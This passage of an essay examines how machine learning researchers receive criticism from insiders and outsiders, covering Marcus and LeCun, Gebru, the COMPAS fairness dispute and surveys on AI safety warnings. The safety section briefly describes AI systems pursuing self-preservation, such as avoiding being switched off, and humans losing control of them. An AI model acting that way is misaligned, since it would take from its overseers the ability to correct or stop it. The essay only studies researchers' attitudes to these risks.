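Some early readers argued that a faster, messier field might make more progress. Lipton and Steinhardt took this seriously. The breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were very expensive and the results so good that waiting for more tests might not have been worth it. This argument resembles LeCun's about steam engines, and someone could use it to reject the criticism without being defensive.

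### A place for refutations

More recent critics complain more about indifference than about resentment. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish corrections of earlier papers. Their examples include a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 for a method of training models on private data. Other researchers found that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one of the paper's proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

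According to Schaeffer and colleagues, reviewers often don't care about the work that a critique corrects, and so see little reason to accept the critique. Less often, reviewers have ties to the criticised work and strongly oppose the critique. One researcher found that a paper's new training method looked good because it was compared with a badly tuned alternative. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it. A published reply to another, famous paper had received 2% as many citations as the original.

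Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal and that most of these stories probably have another side. Still, the experiments on the intergroup sensitivity effect largely leave out the possibility that people are indifferent to criticism. Participants have to read and rate the criticism, whereas a busy researcher can ignore it. Researchers could therefore be polite to critics from their own field and still learn little from them.

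The proposed rules resemble advice on how to criticise a group. Submissions would have to be constructive and discuss the research rather than the researchers. Critics wouldn't have to offer a better method, although LeCun asked Rahimi for one. The criticised authors could reply, which would protect them from mistaken critics. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a refutation whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments.

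### What changed in practice

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt asked conferences to make room for critical writing. NeurIPS now has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal there in 2025, even though the paper criticised conferences for publishing flawed work. In *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*, the organisers say they want to accept a broader range of position papers.

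NeurIPS also added an experimental reproducibility track in 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies that confirm, partly repeat or fail to repeat published results, and studies of how far those results generalise. This is part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted, but they also wanted to publish critiques of reproducible results that don't support the conclusions drawn from them.

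The new track also carries less prestige than they had in mind. Authors must first get their paper accepted by a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They can then present it at NeurIPS, but it doesn't appear in the proceedings.

These changes are hard to credit to any one critic. Joelle Pineau and colleagues had already organised a reproducibility challenge for the 2018 ICLR conference, so that effort didn't begin with Rahimi's speech. The old faults also remain. The badly tuned comparison in the 2025 paper is much like the ones Lipton and Steinhardt complained about seven years earlier. The critics seem to have changed what conferences will publish more than how researchers run their experiments.

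### Gary Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks alone can't do everything a mind does. In January 2018, he argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning needs too much data and reasons poorly, and that researchers would have to add other techniques to reach general intelligence.

Many of the first replies were about the article's content. Tom Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, posted at least ten tweets. In one, which The Next Web reproduced, he called the article disappointing and said it barely mentioned what deep learning had achieved. He also defended deep learning's record in translation, according to Synced (2018). LeCun wrote, "Tom is exactly right."

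A bigger argument broke out that November. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had said in an interview that the field needed to extend the method to reasoning and causality. Marcus agreed and tweeted the interview. In an essay for Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he says he expected a few retweets but got a "Twitterstorm". Marcus also saw the interview as a move towards what he had been arguing for years. Researchers may have objected only to that claim, so the reaction doesn't establish that they accepted the point about reasoning and causality from Bengio but rejected it from Marcus.

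According to the essay, LeCun said that Marcus had no right to criticise deep learning because he didn't develop algorithms. LeCun was more careful in at least one Twitter exchange. He challenged Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives", but added that people can obviously criticise without offering an alternative. They just can't get credit for a solution unless they propose one, he said.

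Marcus had in fact proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra or ordinary software. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* had suggested ways to do this with artificial neurons. So the disagreement was partly about what counts as a practical alternative. In a later open letter to LeCun, Marcus conceded that his biggest positive ideas remained speculative, but pointed to successful hybrid systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry.

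LeCun made much the same demand of Rahimi, an insider. This suggests that he dislikes complaints without solutions, whoever makes them. The demand is harder for outsiders to meet, though, since few of them have the skill or money to build a rival system.

LeCun never questioned whether Rahimi belonged in machine learning, but in 2022 he told ZDNET, a technology news site, that Marcus was "not an AI person" and had never published a peer-reviewed paper on AI. The second claim was false, and ZDNET corrected it (Marcus, 2022, *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*). LeCun and Marcus had been quarrelling in public for years by then, so LeCun may have been angry with Marcus rather than with outsiders in general.

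Whether Marcus is an outsider is also debatable. He had published on AI and founded a company that used deep learning, so he could count as a member of the field under the definition used here. I treat him as an outsider because he made his name in cognitive science and largely argued from it.

### The same doubt from LeCun

By 2022 LeCun was expressing similar doubts. In the ZDNET interview he called current methods "necessary but not sufficient". Lokmat Times' *Most of today's AI will never lead to true human intelligence* (2022) quotes the same words. That year he also wrote, with a co-author, that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Since then he has mainly criticized large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, and the belief that making them bigger will be enough.

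We need a comparison in which an outsider and an insider make the same claim, but these two claims match only in part.

| | Marcus | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" | Current methods are "necessary but not sufficient" |
| Date | 2012 for deep learning, 2019 for language models | Mostly since 2022 |
| Tone | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | There is "absolutely no way" that scaling language models will be enough |
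| Remedy | Neural networks combined with explicit symbols and stored knowledge | Neural networks that learn to predict the world in abstract terms |

Tone can't explain why LeCun might get a better reception, because he is at least as blunt as Marcus. He warned in a January 2026 interview with the *New York Times* that the industry was heading for a "dead end" (summarised in NYU, 2026).

The remedies differ more. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says a system can't predict every detail of a video, so it should learn a simpler description of the scene and make its predictions about that. His version of this, JEPA, would give a machine a "world model", which predicts the results of the machine's actions and so allows it to plan. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus agrees that machines need world models but says JEPA is just another neural network that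 nobody can interpret and that lacks the explicit knowledge reasoning requires.

LeCun tells deep learning researchers that they are training the wrong kind of neural network, while Marcus tells them that neural networks aren't enough. They can accept LeCun's criticism and keep most of their skills and their pride, so they might prefer it even if they didn't know who made it.

Marcus and LeCun also made their criticisms at different times. By November 2025, Marcus could cite a survey in which most of the AI researchers doubted that language models would lead to general intelligence, so LeCun was expressing a common opinion by then. Marcus had started much earlier, when deep learning was winning one contest after another.

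LeCun's reception has been mixed. ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* predicted that he would "tick off a lot of people in his field". Marcus says that Meta sidelined LeCun until he had to leave. But by June 2026 LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). The money shows that investors see promise in his remedy, but not that researchers accept his criticism. It also gives him a financial reason to criticize language models, so colleagues could more easily suspect his motives than those of a critic with nothing to sell.

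Marcus also names Richard Sutton among the insiders who doubt language models. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods using more and more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. It would be hard to accuse him of disliking scale, and his essay runs against Marcus's recommendation to use stored knowledge. We can't tell from Marcus's list how colleagues received him.

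### Who deserves the credit

Marcus now complains mainly that LeCun took over his arguments without acknowledging them. In 2022 Marcus set their statements side by side. In the most striking pair, LeCun said that the field had built a ladder but wanted to go to the moon, and Marcus had written in 2012 that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. But Marcus had introduced this as an old parable, so both men could have found it elsewhere.

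At the time, Marcus said he wouldn't accuse LeCun of plagiarism, because LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. In November 2025, Marcus did accuse him of "plagiarism of ideas", and argued that LeCun turned sharply against language models only after ChatGPT had overtaken Meta's work. That timing is doubtful, because Marcus's own 2022 article quotes LeCun's criticisms two months before ChatGPT came out. But LeCun was still praising one of Meta's language models in November 2022, so he hadn't given up on them altogether.

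LeCun could also reply that he reached his view by another route. He told Manyika that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before simple prediction succeeded with text. In the 2015 article in *Nature* that Marcus often criticises, LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that major progress would come from combining deep learning with complex reasoning. This supports LeCun's claim to have seen the problem. It doesn't support Marcus's claim to have supplied the answer, because the three wanted to do the reasoning with neural networks, not symbols.

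Marcus lists nearly a dozen people whom he thinks LeCun has failed to credit, and some are prominent insiders. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent one of the most widely used neural networks, makes a similar complaint. If they are right, LeCun is ungenerous to both insiders and outsiders, which makes the intergroup sensitivity effect a less likely explanation for the missing credit.

### Whether the doubt is justified

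We can't judge whether the claim is true from how people received it. Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and progress since then is strong evidence against the title's claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, which Scott Aaronson discusses in "The Mathocalypse". The following month AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The researchers who told Marcus in 2022 that there was no wall were right about that, though they may have been rude.

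The narrower claim, that enlarging language models won't be enough for general intelligence, is harder to judge. LeCun says that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which makes them "no longer pure LLMs". Marcus could add that mathematicians check some AI proofs with symbolic software. But the software only checks proofs that something else has to find first. If critics credit every success to some other kind of system, no result could prove them wrong.

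Marcus now focuses more on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues mainly that AI companies can't make a profit, and he accepts that reliability may be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the investment. LeCun made a prediction that is easier to test. He said in spring 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI within two years, or by spring 2027.

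## Complaints about harm from ethicists and journalists

Critics who say that machine learning harms people are hard to sort into insiders and outsiders. Timnit Gebru, for example, co-led a Google team on AI ethics when she and Yann LeCun argued in June 2020. The argument began over a program that sharpens blurry photographs of faces. Users found that it turned Black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. LeCun wrote on Twitter that the program had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and that if it were trained on pictures from Senegal, it would make everyone look African.

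Gebru replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had recently given with a colleague and told him to listen to people from marginalised communities. She did see data as part of the problem, and had co-written a paper warning that models can reproduce or amplify the biases in their data.

Both people in the argument had published machine learning research, so by that measure both were insiders. Tao and Varshney (2021), who recount the argument in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, think each was an insider to something different.

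### Two kinds of outsider

Tao and Varshney distinguish two meanings of "outsider". In the first, which comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, outsiders are researchers who don't belong to the community they study. In the second, they belong to groups that have historically taken little part in the research. A Black woman who studies how face recognition fails on dark skin is an insider in the first sense and an outsider in the second, while the reverse is true of a white man who studies the same failures.

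To see who does this kind of research, Tao and Varshney downloaded the records of every paper on arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their work. They found 71,605 machine learning papers, of which 1,077 (1.5%) were also labeled "computers and society". They then used software to estimate each author's gender and race from their name.

| Papers the authors had posted | Authors | Men | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
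|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on society | 99,460 | 79% | 37% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 50% |
| Both kinds | 1,730 | 78% | 37% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 50% |
| Only on society | 1,904 | 73% | 27% | 7.1% | 9.7% | 57% |

Tao and Varshney conclude that women and Black and Hispanic researchers are better represented in work on machine learning and society than in the rest of machine learning. The differences are small, and guesses about researchers based on their names are crude (the software often confuses Hispanic people with southern Europeans). The share of white authors is also higher, which Tao and Varshney had not predicted and attribute in large part to white women.

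The middle row makes their conclusion less certain, because people who post both kinds of paper look almost exactly like those who never write about society. Nearly all of the difference comes from people who post only on society, and some of them may be lawyers or social scientists who joined a machine learning project once. The figures may therefore reflect who enters from other disciplines more than what machine learning researchers choose to study.

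Tao and Varshney call the argument between LeCun and Gebru "boundary work", sociologists' term for disputes over what counts as science. They think Gebru claimed that experience of discrimination gives researchers special, almost exclusive, insight into biased systems, while LeCun recognised only scientific evidence. This may overstate the difference, because Gebru also told LeCun to consult experts and a tutorial, which anyone can do. She was treating him as a newcomer to her subject, which is much how he had treated Gary Marcus in his own field.

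### Numbers and personal experience

Machine learning researchers may resist complaints about harm because of who makes them, or because they distrust the kind of evidence the complaints rest on. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023, including company developers, academics, volunteers on open source projects and a few activists. Of the 75, 57 were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary and one gave no gender.

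Many of the people Widder questioned regarded ethics as a chore. When asked which tasks they disliked, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a new system, which included ethics questionnaires. One engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out how to complete this paperwork for one product, and her colleagues had left it to her ever since.

Ethics work gained some standing when people could present it as measurement. One engineer disliked filling in model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, because someone else might answer the questions differently. His team was writing software to produce the answers. Others cited books and studies to support their ethical arguments.

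Complaints based on personal experience did worse. A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality noticed that the system gave her white hands, and asked her team to let users choose a skin colour. She first cited papers on how diversity brings users back to a product. When that failed, she described her own experience with the system. Her team told her that nobody had asked for the feature, and eventually made the hands grey.

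Widder concludes that technologists give numbers too much authority and lived experience too little. But the virtual reality case doesn't fully fit this conclusion, because the published papers didn't persuade her colleagues either. They may have discounted anything she said, or they may not have wanted to spend money on a feature that no customer had requested. Widder doesn't say how common such cases were. He found some participants through other participants, and he discloses that he has campaigned against surveillance technology.

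A better comparison is between different complaints by the same person. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini measured how often commercial face analysis systems misclassified people of different genders and skin types. Their results reached the US Congress, and Widder considers them one of the best-known examples of AI going wrong. Gebru also helped invent model cards, which Google promoted. Google's managers were much less pleased with her later paper on language models, which was less about measurement and more about power. The difference suggests the form of a complaint matters, although the later paper also criticised a technology Google had invested in heavily.

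*You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) reports that people on Twitter and Reddit often dismiss research on fairness, and research that uses interviews instead of numbers, as not "real" machine learning. If colleagues think this way, an ethicist who publishes at machine learning conferences may still be treated as an outsider. Other disciplines also dismiss work they see as outside their field. The paper quotes danah boyd of Microsoft, who called academic disciplines in general "brutally myopic".

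Someone would have to give researchers the same complaint with and without numbers, and attribute each version to an insider or an outsider, to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the evidence. *Shooting the messenger*, the experiment on argument quality, suggests that the numbers would help only the insider. But in 2016, a group of journalists got a great deal of attention from researchers by producing numbers.

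### A risk score in Florida

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which accused a computer program called COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some judges consult it when setting bail or sentencing. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years.

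The program was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it made different mistakes.

| Mistake | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the company's defence that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race".

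The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp were angrier. They began their reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, with a quotation about intellectual honesty and said that the reporters didn't appear to know that standards for testing bias existed. They objected that ProPublica had tested people awaiting trial, although the scores were meant for people on probation or parole, and had merged the medium and high risk categories. They also said it had treated a difference in average scores as proof of bias, ignored the accepted tests, and made too much of a result that was not statistically significant.

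Flores and colleagues then ran the test they considered proper on ProPublica's data, comparing rearrest rates for Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS risk rating. Police later rearrested 75% of Black and 73% of white defendants rated high risk, 56% and 53% of those rated medium risk, and 35% and 29% of those rated low risk. By this standard, each rating corresponded to similar rearrest rates for both groups.

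The remarks about the reporters' competence are what one would expect from the intergroup sensitivity effect, and the response looks like experts uniting against journalists they consider ignorant. But Flores and colleagues also thanked the reporters for publishing their data and called concern about racial bias legitimate. They believed that risk scores could help reduce the prison population, and they worried that a scandal based on a mistake might end the chance of reform.

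### How both sides could be right

ProPublica and its critics defined fairness differently. ProPublica looked at people who had not reoffended and asked how many the program had wrongly rated as risky. Its critics looked at people with the same rating and asked how many went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score usually can't give two groups equal results on both measures if one group reoffends at a higher rate. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

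Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. The program identifies two thirds of the people who will reoffend, and two thirds of the people it rates high risk do reoffend. Both fractions are the same for each group, so the program seems fair.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Will not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Rated high risk | 510 | 390 |
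| Rated high risk and will reoffend | 340 | 260 |
| Rated high risk but will not reoffend | 170 | 130 |

The program wrongly rates 170 of the 490 harmless Black defendants (35%) as high risk, compared with 130 of the 610 harmless white defendants (21%). Nobody has treated the two groups differently, but a Black defendant who will stay out of trouble is much more likely to be rated high risk.

Chouldechova's formula gives the general relation:

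False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If p differs between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the program produces no false positives.

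In the example, someone could equalize the false positive rates by lowering the Black rate to 21% while keeping the high risk rating equally reliable. But the program would then miss 59% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 33% of the white ones.

The real figures follow the same pattern. From ProPublica's error rates and Chouldechova's rates of reoffending, we can calculate that about 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a higher risk rating reoffended. Because these percentages are close, the program was roughly fair by its defenders' definition, though it was clearly unfair by ProPublica's.

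Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores in general. They considered three conditions: a given score should imply the same chance of reoffending in both groups, people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and people who won't reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. No method, including a human judge's estimates, can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

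### From an accusation to a research subject

Both Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. started from the journalists' charge and took it seriously. Chouldechova attributed the unequal error rates to unequal rates of reoffending, but also showed how they could still do harm. If a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, Black defendants who would never have reoffended will on average serve more time than white defendants who would never have reoffended either.

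Many other researchers followed. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, refers to a "flood of academic research" after the ProPublica article. By 2019 the concern was common in machine learning. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at the field's main conferences. Respondents ranked bias in criminal justice among the five most important of 13 problems for companies and governments to manage, and gave it slightly more weight than the American public did.

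Machine learning researchers' interest in ProPublica's accusation is evidence against the idea that the field ignores outsiders, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. ProPublica accused a company that sold software to courts, and COMPAS is a fairly basic statistical tool, so most machine learning researchers were closer to bystanders than to members of the accused group. Their interest is still a little surprising, because experiments have found that bystanders also prefer insider critics. They might have been less receptive if ProPublica had criticized their own papers.

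According to Narayanan, fairness also appealed to computer scientists because they could set aside courts and prisons and work on a clean mathematical problem. This turned a moral charge into a question of technical competence, which people usually find easier to accept. ProPublica had also complained that Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so defendants couldn't see what their scores were based on. Others object to locking people up for crimes they haven't yet committed, however accurate the predictions. Narayanan thinks that such objections got less attention than unequal error rates, and that the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm.

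Researchers responded to the part of the criticism that they knew how to study, and they might have done the same if a colleague had raised it. Narayanan was part of the movement and now criticises it from what he calls "the outside", so he is also hard to classify as an insider or an outsider.

Ten years later, scholars are still arguing about ProPublica's data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) points out that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily, then the figures of 51% and 39% partly measure police behaviour, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will repeat the bias. Chouldechova's formula still holds, but the rates used in it may be wrong. The paper also concludes that models like COMPAS make the racial bias in the data worse, and that correcting for it need not make predictions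 of violent crime less accurate.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known dispute over a complaint about harm began inside a company. In 2020 Gebru, the computational linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from the internet text they learn from. They also argued that these models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning, so people may mistake fluent text for understanding.

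Google's managers asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, who led AI research there, told staff that the paper overlooked work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru left the company in December. She said Google had fired her. Google said she had threatened to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation.

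Dean's stated objection was that the paper lacked some references, which reviewers often request and authors usually add. Tao and Varshney suspect a deeper disagreement, in which the managers wanted a purely technical analysis and disliked the paper's discussion of whose views language models spread and whose they drown out. Bender wrote on Twitter that calling such work "political" and "non-scientific" was a way of keeping science for the privileged.

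Their explanation has some support in Widder's interviews, in which quantified work also had higher status. But Google had a simpler motive, because it was building large language models and few companies want their own staff to publish warnings about their products. A warning containing only measurements might have caused just as much trouble.

The field also reacted differently from the managers. A conference on fairness and accountability accepted the paper, and thousands of people, including many Google employees and academic researchers, signed a letter supporting Gebru. Others disagreed with the paper's arguments. Yoav Goldberg, a language processing researcher, argued that it blamed model size for problems that smaller models also have, and that it presented one side of a political question as if it were the only one.

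Employees who criticize their company run risks that outside critics don't, even if managers dislike both equally, because a company can dismiss only its own employees. Google had no power over a linguist at a university, who could publish what she liked. Gebru's treatment is therefore not clear evidence of the black sheep effect, in which a group punishes its own members more harshly than outsiders.

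The paper's mixed authorship could have provided a natural experiment if readers had responded to Bender and Gebru separately. But the argument about Gebru's job soon drew more attention than the argument about the paper, and anyone who commented on one seemed to be taking sides on the other.

### Ethics statements at conferences

In 2020, while Google was arguing about one paper, NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, required authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Technical reviewers could pass worrying papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers. The following year the conference replaced the compulsory section with questions in a checklist, but other conferences had begun to adopt similar policies.

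The new rules caused an argument that Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2023), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe as heated, with some name-calling and threats of "cancellation". They divide the participants into "atomists", who think scientists should establish facts and leave values to others, and "holists", who think that facts and values can't be separated and that researchers owe society some care about how people use their work. (Of the three authors, one leans towards each side and one is in between.)

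The atomists objected that ethical standards vary between people and countries, so a student could struggle to satisfy them. They also argued that most technology can do good or harm, depending on the user, and that early restrictions might block ideas that would later prove valuable. Greene and colleagues give the example of Fruit, a chess program released in 2004. It was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers built on its ideas until their programs became almost unbeatable.

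The objection most relevant to outsiders is that ethics reviewers may not understand the papers. For example, a researcher might invent a method for explaining a language model's behaviour and use it to show that the model is biased. An ethics reviewer might then reject the paper because of the bias, even though finding it shows that the method works. Greene and colleagues say they know of unwarranted rejections from their own experience, and suggest that ethics reviewers from the humanities should first spend time in industry or a computer science department.

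When Australians judged foreign critics, the critics' experience of Australia made no difference. Experience of the field may matter more in machine learning, because a reviewer who confuses a method with the model it examines has made a specific mistake. But technical reviewers make mistakes too, and authors often complain about them without suggesting that they train in another field. If researchers forgive a bad technical review more easily than an equally bad ethics review, lack of expertise can't be the whole reason.

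The loudest opponents may also have been unrepresentative. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, conducted in the autumn before NeurIPS introduced its rules, 59% of the researchers supported reviewing work before publication if it had "some chance of adverse impact". Only 17% of those invited took part, and people who care about ethics may have been more likely to respond. Supporting review in principle is easier than accepting it for one's own paper. Still, unlike the people arguing on Twitter, the respondents had no audience to impress.

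The survey had no question about who should do the reviewing. A researcher might welcome a review by colleagues but resent the same review by a philosopher. NeurIPS could test this by sending some authors identical ethical comments, signed by a machine learning researcher in half the cases and by an ethicist in the other half, and asking the authors how fair the comments were.

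## Warnings about safety from researchers and from rationalists

Nobody seems to have tested whether machine learning researchers react differently to the same safety warning when it appears under an insider's name rather than an outsider's. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) is the closest study, a small pilot in which about 28 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each one.

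Rationalists warned early, and many researchers now agree, that people may build AI systems far more capable than themselves without knowing how to give those systems the goals they intend. People could then lose control of the systems, and everyone might die. Researchers call the problem of giving AI the right goals "alignment", and a threat to humanity's survival an "existential risk". The introductions deal with this warning, some more directly than others.

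### Eight introductions

The table lists the introductions in order of preference, which combines how much participants liked each one, agreed with it and found it informative.

| Rank | Author | Background | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning researcher | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Not an AI researcher | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Machine learning researcher | 2 |
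| 4 | John Schulman | Machine learning researcher | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Machine learning researcher | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a grant-maker | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher | 4 |

If each of the five insiders is paired with each of the three outsiders, the insider ranks higher in 11 of the 15 pairs. But if background made no difference, chance would favour insiders at least this much about one time in five. Adding more participants would not reduce this uncertainty, because they would still be comparing the same eight authors.

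Gates and Christiano were exceptions. Gates came second with a talk about interviews with around 100 AI researchers, so the audience was hearing what its own colleagues thought. Participants probably also knew that Gates was running the study, and may have been polite. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, came sixth.

In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers, which is the most direct sign in the study that they cared who was speaking. They also disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted evidence instead of speculation, but those complaints could apply to an insider as well.

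The study can't separate these preferences, because author, content and style all varied together and participants could see the authors' names. Cotra and Carlsmith argued directly that AI could bring catastrophe. Steinhardt mostly argued that AI systems can change in surprising ways as they grow, which is easier for a researcher to accept. Participants may have preferred Steinhardt's posts because they found less in them to disagree with.

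Everyone also went through the material in the same order, and Carlsmith's talk was the first long argument that AI was a serious danger. It may have ranked lower because people were most surprised when they reached it. Tiredness doesn't explain the ranking, since the last two pieces did fairly well.

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) allows a rough comparison of different openings by the same speaker. Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate in machine learning and talked to between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. They took him less seriously when he began with human extinction than when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its answers. These are one man's recollections, but they suggest that how seriously an insider is taken depends on his opening, and that Carlsmith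 might have done badly in the pilot even under Steinhardt's name.

Hobbhahn found most people more open than he had expected, but they seldom changed their research, and some only redescribed it to sound like safety work. The few professors he met were quicker to dismiss the subject than the students were. He suggests this was because they had more invested in their current work, he was junior to them, and they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing.

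### What researchers know and how much they worry

Researchers may also resist a warning because they don't know the ideas behind it. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The table shows how well they knew four ideas from safety research.

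| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. It is the idea most closely tied to the rationalists and the one the fewest respondents knew.

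Researchers who do not know a term have not necessarily rejected the people who use it. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, or had only heard of it. 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This claim is close to instrumental convergence, a term that far fewer respondents knew.

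Most respondents (77%) also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, perhaps because they take the danger seriously but think the strongest warnings go too far.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so concern may lead to knowledge. Some of the correlation may also come from the few safety researchers among the respondents, who know the terms and worry more.

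The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly assigned each participant to read an essay by Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy, or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the readings had a clear effect on what people believed.

That doesn't mean the speaker is unimportant. Only 87 people reached the questions after the readings, about 22 per reading. A simple comparison of two groups that small would detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is typical of the intergroup sensitivity effect, only about one time in six. The readings also made different arguments, as they did in the pilot.

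### Bostrom, Etzioni and Russell

Different people have publicly given versions of this warning for more than a decade. AI improved enormously over those years, so people who spoke later had an easier case to make.

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. After Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates began to repeat it, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of them was an AI researcher and turned to "actual AI researchers". One was Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy.

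However, researchers were willing to be associated with these outsiders. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a post on a personal blog, lists the signatories of an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni signed it, as did Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. The letter was mild and proposed more research, so researchers had little reason to resent it.

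In 2016 Etzioni set out to show that experts didn't share Bostrom's fears. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he sent 193 fellows of the main American AI association one question, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat.

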